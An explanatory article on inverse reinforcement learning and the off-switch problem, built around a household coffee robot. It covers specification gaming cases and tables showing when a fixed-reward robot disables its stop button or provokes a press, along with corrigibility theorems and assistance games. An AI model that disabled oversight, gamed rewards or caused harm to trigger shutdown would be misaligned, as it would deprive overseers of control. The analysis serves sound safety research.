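# Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour, including when they press the stop button

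## Why can people not simply tell a machine what they want, and what has a stop button to do with it?

Reinforcement learning is the standard way of building machines that learn to act. A designer writes a rule that scores what happens, and a program tries out behaviour and keeps what scores well. But people are bad at writing scores that match what they want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program instead observes what a person does and works out which score would explain it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed an early version in 1998, according to a 2020 article in Quanta Magazine. Switching a machine off is also behaviour, so it may carry information about what the person wanted.

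### Coffee, an armchair and a rug

A household robot, for example, carries coffee from the kitchen door to an armchair, with a rug in between. The straight path over the rug is two metres long, and the path around it is three.

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of situations and actions. For example, the robot starts at the door with a full cup, moves forward to the edge of the rug, moves again, and continues to the armchair. A *policy* is a rule for what the robot does in each situation, such as "at the edge of the rug, go straight on". A *reward function* gives every trajectory a number that measures how good it is for the person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) defines reward functions over whole trajectories. Suppose the designer awards 12 points for a full cup at the armchair and takes off 1 for each metre travelled. The route over the rug scores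 10 and the detour scores 9, so a robot that maximises this reward goes over the rug.

The person in the armchair would rather the robot didn't carry a full cup over the rug, because coffee stains. She would take 3 points off any trip that does, which leaves 7 for the straight line and 9 for the detour. The designer doesn't disagree with her, but tested the robot on bare floorboards and never thought of rugs. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe the general pattern, in which a designer writes a reward that works in the training scenes they have in mind, and the same reward later makes the machine behave wrongly on new terrain. They conclude that a written reward is only an observation about what the designer wants, and that a machine should interpret it in the context in which the designer wrote it.

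A longer list of instructions is hard to write because people don't think of requirements they would never have to state to another person. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that when people are asked about self-driving cars, they name only collision avoidance. But she has sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid something like a drifting plastic bag. The same problem arises in small tasks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

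*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, a simulated robot trains on it, and the language model revises the reward based on the results. In one task, the robot has to scratch a patient's itch. The trained robot earned at least 75% on the benchmark's own reward for scratching, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It scored low on a separate measure of the patient's preferences. Nine learned policies for walking and crawling also passed the 75% mark, and two of the paper's authors judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these scored about as well. Since the scripted policies involved no learning, their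 scores show that the benchmark's reward was at fault, even if the learning algorithm also contributed to the unnatural movement.

How often this happens depends heavily on who writes the reward and for what. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) looked at rewards from two automated reward-writing systems over 20 manipulation tasks and found that 10.4% of one system's rewards and 4.7% of the other's let the robot score highly while failing the task. The evidence on human designers is weaker. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked authors in that field how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This method removes only the faults that turn up in the trials, and the rug was not in them.

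Experience has not solved the problem. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a program playing a boat-racing game. It circled in a lagoon hitting the same three targets and scored on average 20% higher than human players, without needing to finish the race. Ten years later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained why its language models had begun to fill their answers with goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality scored answers with such creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. Better learning algorithms may make the problem worse because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, they can find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would miss.

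### What a fixed reward does to a stop button

A person who sees the robot roll towards the rug can press stop. Alan Turing mentioned this idea in a 1951 radio talk, as "turning off the power at strategic moments". This is enough for many machines. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which cannot interfere with anyone who wants to shut it down. The difficulty starts when a machine can affect the button and maximises a fixed reward, because being stopped is then scored by that reward like any other event.

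Suppose finishing the trip scores 10 points, as before, and the robot estimates the chance of a press at 0.3 whichever route it takes. It can leave the button alone, disable it, or provoke a press, for example by tilting the cup over the rug. Disabling the button loses 1 point for the delay and lowers the chance of a press to 0. Provoking a press also loses 1 point and raises the chance to 1. The table gives the expected score (the average weighted by probability) of each option for three values that a designer might assign to a stop.

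| Score for a stop | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 10 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 15 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 15 − 1 = 14 |

If being stopped scores 0, the robot disables the button, and it needs no survival instinct to do so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Russell's version of the point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Some ways of avoiding a press are harmless. If the person pressed only when the robot rolled onto the rug, a detour around the rug would also prevent the press, and it would lower the robot's score by 1, just as cutting the button's wire would. But the robot would choose between the two only by their effect on its score, so it would cut the wire if it found a way to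 do so that lowered its score by less than 1.

When a stop is worth 15, the robot tries to get the button pressed. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) recommends deliberately building such machines, on the grounds that one with access to its own off-button will simply press it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already described a more dangerous case in *Corrigibility* (2015), where the machine cannot reach the button and deliberately does harm so that people will press it.

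Soares and colleagues prove in general that any action that gives up some score to make a press less likely is worth taking if the stop score is low enough, and that any action that gives up some score to make a press more likely is worth taking if the stop score is high enough. Thornley extends the result to a wider class of agents than those that maximise an expected score, and adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up early on to control the button later. These results hold because leaving the button alone yields an average of two outcomes, finishing and stopping, and an average is never better than the better of the two. Unless the outcomes score the same, a machine that can steer towards the better one without giving anything up will do so.

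That suggests making them score the same, which appears to work in the middle row of the table but is fragile. If interfering takes 1 point off the robot's score, neither kind of interference is worthwhile for the robot as long as the stop score is between about 6.7 and 11.4. If the robot finds a way of interfering that takes off only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.7 and 10.1, and if interfering takes nothing off, the stop score must be exactly 10. A more capable machine will presumably find ways of interfering that take off less.

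The value of finishing can also change. If a biscuit is added to the tray, finishing scores 14 while a stop still scores 10, so leaving the button alone yields 12.8 and disabling it yields 13. If half the coffee spills, finishing scores 5, so leaving the button alone yields 6.5 and provoking a press yields 9. Soares and colleagues give the example of a machine that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. They add that the designer may not know the value of finishing to begin with. Utility indifference is a technique that keeps correcting the stop score as the machine works, but it has problems of its own. A machine that is indifferent to the press also has no reason to keep the button working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that the button's parts or computing power may have some other slight use, which is enough to make dismantling it the better option.

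In the lecture slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell attributes the difficulty to the designer having to write the reward before she knows whether she will want to stop the robot. If she knew, she would have little need for a button. A fixed reward still commits her to a robot that scores better either with the button pressed or with it unpressed.

### The press as evidence

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that theorems of this kind, Thornley's in particular, ignore how a request to stop changes a machine's beliefs. A person who asks for a stop has probably seen something wrong, so a machine that receives the request should expect worse results from carrying on. This is a good objection where the machine's goal already covers what the person cares about. It does not help with the coffee robot, whose fixed reward is no lower if the rug gets stained. The request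 may raise the robot's estimate of the chance of a stain, but its best plan stays the same. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects advanced machines to be so unconcerned with human preferences needs to argue for it, and that the theorem does not provide that argument.

One can also build the concern in by not giving the machine the reward function. It starts with several candidates, say one on which the rug does not matter and one on which it does, and its task is to do well by the true one, which only the person knows. A press then stops the machine and also shifts its estimate towards the candidates under which a person would have pressed. Such a machine may have a reason to leave the button working, because the press can correct a mistake about the goal itself. The off-switch game, a one-step model, makes that claim exact. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because the press must also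 be informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark in presenting the game that a machine that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves as if the average of the candidates were the truth.

### Bayes' rule and a person who makes mistakes

To learn from a press, or from any other choice, the robot needs a rule for revising probabilities and a model of how people choose. The probability it gives to a candidate reward function before an observation is the *prior*, and the revised probability afterwards is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

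P(r | choice) = P(choice | r) × P(r) / P(choice)

Here r is a candidate reward function, P(r) is its prior, and P(choice | r) is the probability that a person with that reward function would make this choice. The denominator sums the numerator over all candidates so that the posteriors add up to 1.

For P(choice | r) most of the literature assumes that people are *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, and err less often when more is at stake. With two options A and B the formula, as Jeon and colleagues write it, is

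P(A | r) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at very high β she almost never makes a mistake. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person's average reward is within some margin of the best available and that her choices are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin means a lower β. *The Off-Switch Game* uses β for the inverse quantity, so there β = 0 means a perfectly rational person.

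Suppose the robot stops at the edge of the rug and asks which way to go, and the person points to the detour. If the rug does not matter to her, the straight line is worth 10 and the detour 9. If it does matter, they are worth 7 and 9. Let the prior be 0.5 for each candidate and let β be 1. A person who does not mind about the rug would still choose the detour with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, by mistake. A person who minds would choose it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. The posterior that the rug matters is therefore

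(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) ≈ 0.77

In the model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β still at 1, a person picks the worse option 27% of the time when the options differ by 1 point, 12% when they differ by 2, and about once in 22,000 choices when they differ by 10. So β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the predictions unchanged.

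How much the robot learns from her answer depends on the β it assumes. At β = 0 the posterior stays at 0.5, since a random answer carries no information. At β = 5 it rises to 0.99. A wrong assumption can therefore mislead the robot. A person who does not care about the rug, and whose real β is 1, will point to the detour about one time in four. When she does, a robot that assumes β = 5 will become almost certain that she cares about the rug.

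## How can a machine infer a reward function by watching someone act?

When the person in the armchair fetches her own coffee and carries the full cup around the rug, she makes the same choice as when she pointed to the detour, and a robot watching her can learn from it without asking. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inferring a reward function is more useful than copying her route, because the reward function still applies after someone moves the rug. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

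### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell start with a person who never makes a mistake and a robot that knows her whole policy. The robot divides the world into states, such as "at the edge of the rug with a full cup", and for each state and action it knows the probability of every state that could come next. What it lacks is R, the list of rewards, with one number per state. Write a₁ for the action that the person takes in each state, and a for any other action open to her. Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every such a,

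(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P₁ is the table of next-state probabilities under her own actions, and Pₐ is the same table for action a. I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward she can expect from that state onwards if she keeps to her policy. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the action she takes leads to a next state that is on average at least as valuable as the one any other action would lead to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this in a few lines. An optimal action maximises R(s) plus γ times the average value of the next state, and R(s) drops out because it is the same whatever she does in s.

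The person is at the edge of the rug with her coffee, and γ is 0.9. She can reach the armchair by taking one step on the rug or by turning aside and taking two steps on bare floor. Reaching the armchair is worth 10, each step on bare floor is worth 0, and the step on the rug is worth an unknown r. (Discounting replaces the earlier penalty of 1 point per metre.) Stepping onto the rug has value r + 0.9 × 10 = r + 9, and stepping onto the bare floor has value 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Since she turns aside, 8.1 must be at least r + 9, so r is at most −0.9.

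Every r of −0.9 or less passes the test. If the robot doesn't know what the armchair is worth either, a reward of zero everywhere also passes. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the remaining rewards. One favours rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and the other favours small rewards with most states at zero. The two rules conflict in this example. If no reward may be larger than 10 in size, the margin rule puts the rug at −10, while a strong preference for small rewards puts it at −0.9, and her walk is equally consistent with both.

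### Probabilities over reward functions

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidates and gave each a probability. They also dropped the assumption that the person never errs. Their model of her is the noisily rational one, applied to the whole future instead of a single outcome:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward, under candidate r, if she does a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, and the sum runs over every action b available in s. After watching several actions, the robot multiplies their probabilities and applies Bayes' rule to the product. Multiplying is valid only if her policy stays the same. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that she is pursuing her reward rather than trying things out.

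In the coffee example, the robot considers three candidate reward functions. In the first, the rug does not matter. In the second, carrying a full cup over the rug loses 3 points. In the third, walking on the rug loses 3 points, with or without a cup. Each candidate has a prior probability of one third, β is 1, and each metre walked still loses 1 point. The robot first sees her carry a full cup around the rug, and later sees her walk back across it with the cup empty.

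| Candidate | Prior | Chance of detour with full cup | Posterior after detour | Chance of crossing with empty cup | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rug does not matter | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| No full cups over the rug | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| No walking on the rug | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The detour makes it unlikely that the rug does not matter, but it cannot separate the other two candidates, because both predict it equally well. Even after five detours with a full cup, the probability that the rug does not matter is about 0.001, and the other two each remain at almost exactly 0.5. Separating them requires a trip for which their predictions differ, such as the walk back with an empty cup.

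To choose its own route, the robot should plan for the average of the candidate reward functions if it will learn nothing more, as in the off-switch game, with each candidate weighted here by its posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove this by noting that the expected score of any fixed plan is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging the rewards first gives the same total. After the first observation, the detour's average score is 0.3 points higher than crossing's, even when the robot carries an empty cup. After both observations, crossing scores about 0.7 points higher with an empty cup, but the detour still scores higher with a full one.

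The prior matters a good deal here, and the older method already relied on one implicitly. Ramachandran and Amir show that, when the person is perfect and the robot knows her whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior in which most states have rewards near zero. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's, and acting on the reward it inferred lost less value. The "experts" in these tests were two programs, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead, so the tests included mistakes, but only of these simple kinds.

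Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the probabilities from single actions to whole paths. They describe each path by counts of its features, such as metres walked and rug crossings with a full cup, and give each feature a weight. The reward of a path is the weighted sum of its counts, and

P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They arrive at this formula by looking for a distribution over paths whose average counts match the person's. Many distributions do, and they take the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. To find the weights, the program compares the person's average counts with those that its current weights predict, and adjusts the weights until the two agree. If the person goes around the rug on nine trips out of ten,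 the detour has to be worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points more than the straight line. With a metre fixed at 1 point, the penalty for crossing comes out at about 3.2. The formula needs no separate β, since the size of the weights shows how reliable she is.

If two ways of behaving have the same average counts, they earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A robot that matches the person's counts can therefore do about as well as she does, by her own standard, without learning what that standard is. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) had already used this result.

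A model that assigns probabilities to whole paths can give different results from one that assigns them to individual actions. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch. In the path model, each route has a probability of one third. In the action model, the driver first chooses between two roads, so the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each. If drivers spread themselves evenly across the routes, two thirds of them will take the shared stretch. A robot using the action model would expect only half to take it, and would wrongly conclude that drivers like that stretch, when it just leads to more routes.

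They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. The program learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from only its start and end.

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% right |
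|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities over actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Probabilities over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The path model scores highest, but it beats plain travel time by only about six points of shared distance. The test also measures only how well a reward predicts routes, and a reward can do that without being what the drivers cared about.

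### Why watching does not settle the answer

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so perfect behaviour can never rule it out. Mistakes help to rule it out. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that in maximum-entropy models a constant reward does not explain every behaviour. Under a constant reward, a noisily rational person at the edge of the rug would cross it half the time, which does not match a person who goes around it nine times out of ten. Her one crossing in ten also reveals the size of the penalty. If she had gone around every time, a penalty of 30 would fit at least as well as one of 3.

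But even a noisily rational person leaves infinitely many candidates standing. Adding the same constant to every state is harmless, because it changes no decision in any environment of this kind. Other changes are less innocent. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, set out all the rewards that produce a given policy π over a fixed number of steps:

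r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ × (average of ν over next states)

The numbers ν can be anything, and may also change from step to step. They add ν(s) to the person's reward for being in state s and subtract the discounted ν of the state she moves to. Along any path these terms cancel, except for the first ν(s), which is the same for every path from that starting state. The total reward of each of those paths therefore changes by the same amount, so her behaviour stays the same.

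Shehab and colleagues point out that someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. For example, a person who walks from the kitchen to the armchair may like the armchair or want to get out of the kitchen, and the walk looks the same either way. If the armchair is taken away for repair, she has no reason to leave the kitchen if she only wanted the armchair, but as much reason as before if she wanted to get out of the kitchen. Abbeel and Ng's consolation doesn't apply here, because a machine that matches her behaviour in one place can't infer from that what she would do in another.

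So far we have assumed that the person tends to choose what is better for her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and errors. The robot sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, for instance a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function. Watching her for longer cannot help, because they already assume that the robot knows her policy perfectly.

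The exact opposite of the true reward function fits the person's behaviour equally well if the sign of β is also reversed. This is because the formula for a noisily rational person depends only on β times the reward, and (−β) × (−r) = β × r. For example, a person with β = 1 who minds coffee on the rug takes the detour with probability 0.88. A person with β = −1 and the opposite rewards would love a stain, but she usually picks what is worse for her, so she also takes the detour with probability 0.88. The model in the previous pages rules out this second person only by assuming that β is positive, which no observation established.

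The natural reply is that the reversed story is absurdly contrived, and that a sensible learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann answer it by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs, so the opposite explanation is about as short as the true one. Some useless explanations are shorter still:

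- The person wants nothing, and her planner just produces this behaviour.
- She gets a point for each action that she in fact takes, and greedily collects the points.
- She loses a point for each action that she in fact takes, and greedily seeks out the losses.

A program can build each of these from the policy with very little extra code. A realistic account would be longer, because it would have to state how strong each of her biases is. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short programs therefore works against the realistic account.

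Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable programming language, reversing an account adds almost nothing to its length. They only conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and support this with examples of how people disagree about what is rational. The proof is enough for their main point. Inference from behaviour can still work, and they say that existing methods do well on many well-specified problems, but part of the answer has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. They call that part *normative assumptions*, and note that people must already share some, since people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

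### More environments and stated assumptions

The robot can remove some of the ambiguity by watching the person in several situations, as with the empty cup. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh worked out how much ambiguity this can remove. In their model, a person has the same private reward in every task, such as a concern for safety or courtesy, and each task adds its own known reward. Once the robot has seen a perfect demonstration in each of enough different tasks, the only ambiguity left is the harmless constant.

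If the robot can choose the tasks, it needs only a few, because it can search by halving. Suppose it could offer the person extra points for crossing the rug with a full cup. She refuses 1 point and accepts 3, so it tries 2, and further offers show that 2 is where she switches. Since the detour loses her 1 point for distance, crossing the rug must lose her 3 before the bonus. Amin and colleagues design a task that does this for every state at once, so each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state. Ten demonstrations narrow a range of −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002.

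In most homes, the robot doesn't choose its tasks. In this setting, it keeps a region of rewards that are still possible, acts on the reward at the centre, and receives a demonstration only when its plan falls short by more than a set tolerance. After each mistake, it cuts the region through the centre and discards one side. If the reward has d unknown numbers and the tolerance is ε, the robot makes at most 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, or about 100 for three unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1. This is the worst case, with tasks chosen to be as awkward as possible, but each mistake is a real failure in front of the person. If the tasks never vary, the robot may never identify the reward, though it can then manage by copying the person.

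None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann. The halving search treats each refusal as proof of what she values, but someone who wouldn't mind a stain, and always overestimates by 3 points how much she will mind, would respond to every offer just as she does. More tasks help only if we also assume something about her errors. The usual assumption, noisy rationality, is false in known ways. People's mistakes are often systematic, and a repeated mistake distorts the inference more than a random one. If she goes around the rug out of habit, because a table once stood there, the robot in the example is almost certain after five trips that she cares about the rug.

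Researchers have tried to do better by modelling particular biases, such as planning too few steps ahead or discounting the future inconsistently, and inferring these along with the reward. Others make assumptions about the reward. Shehab and colleagues allow the reward to change over time and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extends a single fixed reward over as many steps as it can explain, and starts a new one only where the old one fails. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable amount of computing time. A preference for simplicity works here, despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the method fixes the planner in advance by assuming that the person is noisily rational.

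A method can also avoid choosing a single reward. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the centroid, a kind of average, of all the rewards that explain the behaviour to carry that behaviour over to new environments or new constraints. This resembles planning for the average candidate in the Bayesian method and has the same weakness. The average depends on how much weight each reward gets, and the observed behaviour does not determine those weights.

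People may also still be finding out what they like, which breaks Ramachandran and Amir's assumption that the policy stays fixed. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film recommender whose user samples several genres before settling on thrillers. In their model the learner sees her own rewards and the observer sees only her actions. What the observer can find out depends on how she learns:

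- Suppose only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. Then the observer can learn her best action, simply by betting on whatever she did last. It cannot in general learn how much anything else is worth. Someone who always takes the same option may find the others worthless, or may find them just as good.
- Suppose instead that she is noisily rational about her current estimates, and that these approach the truth. Then the observer can count how often she takes each action and turn the frequencies into rewards. If she learns reasonably fast, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero, though the guarantee is weak for actions that she seldom takes.

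The second result again depends on her making mistakes and on the observer knowing her β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that real people do not fit the model well, because a noisily rational person must estimate every option's value accurately and then choose imperfectly among them.

### When the person knows that the machine is learning

The methods above assume that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), argue that this is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a cup of coffee efficiently shows a robot little about where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot has been left on the heat. They also point out that a robot should not adopt the person's reward as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should want her to have some rather than want coffee for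 itself.

Their model is now usually called an *assistance game*. It has two players, a person H and a robot R, and consists of

- a set of states S, and a set of actions for each player
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, where θ stands for everything about the person's goal that the robot does not know
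- one reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ.

At the start, chance picks a state and a θ, and only the person sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The person's policy may depend on θ, but the robot's can depend only on what it has seen. A pair of policies is optimal if it maximises

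J = E[Σ γᵗ · R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)]

that is, the expected discounted total, averaged over the possible goals as well. Nothing in the definition rewards teaching or learning. Both pay off anyway, because the robot can earn more of the shared reward once it knows more about θ. A similar model by Fern and colleagues from 2014 treated the person as part of the environment, which gives her no reason to teach.

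Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over θ, not the whole history. This makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games in which each player's private information keeps growing, though it can still be very hard.

A small example shows that the best way to teach a task can differ from the best way to perform it. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She moves first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, which means she slightly prefers staples.

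If she does what is best on her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who considered only her own turn would do so only at exactly 0.5.

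A robot that assumes every demonstration shows someone doing the task as well as they can therefore has the wrong model of anyone who is trying to help it learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to depart from expert demonstrations in order to teach the robot, and they warn designers to allow for this.

Their experiment tested how much teaching could help an ordinary learner. A simulated person first steered the robot from the centre of a grid in which some areas were more rewarding than others. The robot applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to the path, then started from a random square and acted on what it had inferred. In one condition the simulated person took the most rewarding path. In the other she gave up some reward to make the features of her path resemble those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her goals. The researchers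 ran both conditions on the same 500 random reward functions, once with 3 features and once with 10.

Teaching did better than expert demonstration with both numbers of features and on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate, the error in that estimate, and the difference between the behaviour it predicted and the true behaviour. In the illustrated example, the expert path goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that area is. The teaching path visits both good areas. A follow-up varied how close to perfect the robot assumed the person to be, and a middling assumption worked best. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing. If it assumes perfect behaviour, many different rewards would lead to the same path, so the teacher can't show it which one is right.

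No people took part in the experiment, and the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which real users don't. The mathematics also assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that clearly infeasible in practice, and leave open how a person and a robot would come to understand each other.

For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plan. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it moves the building further from it. The assistant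 needs little knowledge of the plan to help with some tasks, such as digging out the foundation, but a lot to help with others, such as decorating.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO could build a house when it knew the plan, but was of little use when it didn't. Early in training, most of its guesses about blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting by using a neural network to predict the rewards and the person's next actions, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero to plan from those predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistants over 1,000 rounds, using houses that were not in the training data and a program trained by imitation in place of a person.

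| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person placed and broke about a fifth fewer blocks, and more of the house got built. Switching off the search during play made no difference, so the benefit of the search came from using it during training.

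The result depends on how well the simulated person resembles a real one, just as all these methods depend on a model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also tested the assistant with real players, who needed significantly fewer actions with it than when building alone. The players rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. This is good evidence that assistance games can work at scale when the goal is a definite plan and every block is right or wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models this way, instead of by the usual method of rewarding answers that people rate highly, but most of what people ask a language model for is much less clearly defined than a house plan.

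The assistant also learned from being corrected. In one game it built the walls too high, and the player broke a single block at the top. The assistant worked out the intended height from that and removed the rest of the extra blocks.

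## What does a press of the stop button say about what the person wants?

The player who broke one block at the top of the wall showed the assistant how high the wall should be, but a person who presses stop doesn't show the machine what she wants instead. She may want another route, a slower one, or no coffee at all. Jeon and colleagues remark that earlier work had not spelled out how to learn a reward from such a sparse signal, and they offer a way to do it.

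### "Off" and "do nothing"

One approach treats almost everything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, often one that nobody has written down. To interpret the choice, the robot needs the *choice set*, which is everything the person could have done, and a *grounding function*, which turns each option into a trajectory. It needs the grounding function because a reward function can only score trajectories, not sentences or button presses.

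When inferring what a person wants, the options she did not take matter as much as the one she took. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have told it to. Jeon and colleagues also treat a pristine carpet as the result of a choice, since people could have walked on it and evidently went around. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback in the same terms, though stops are not among them.

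With a stop button, the choice set has two members, "off" and "do nothing". "Do nothing" stands for the trajectory the robot was going to execute. "Off" stands for the trajectory so far, followed by standing still for the rest of the time. If the person is noisily rational, then

P(off | r) = exp(β·r(stopped)) / [exp(β·r(stopped)) + exp(β·r(continued))]

and the probability that she does nothing is 1 minus this. If she never makes mistakes, a press simply means that r(stopped) is at least as large as r(continued).

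The trajectory in which the robot stops and the one in which it continues are identical up to the press. If a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps, the shared part cancels and only the difference in what follows matters. The robot therefore treats a press as a judgement on what it was about to do. Finding the earlier action that led to the press requires other methods.

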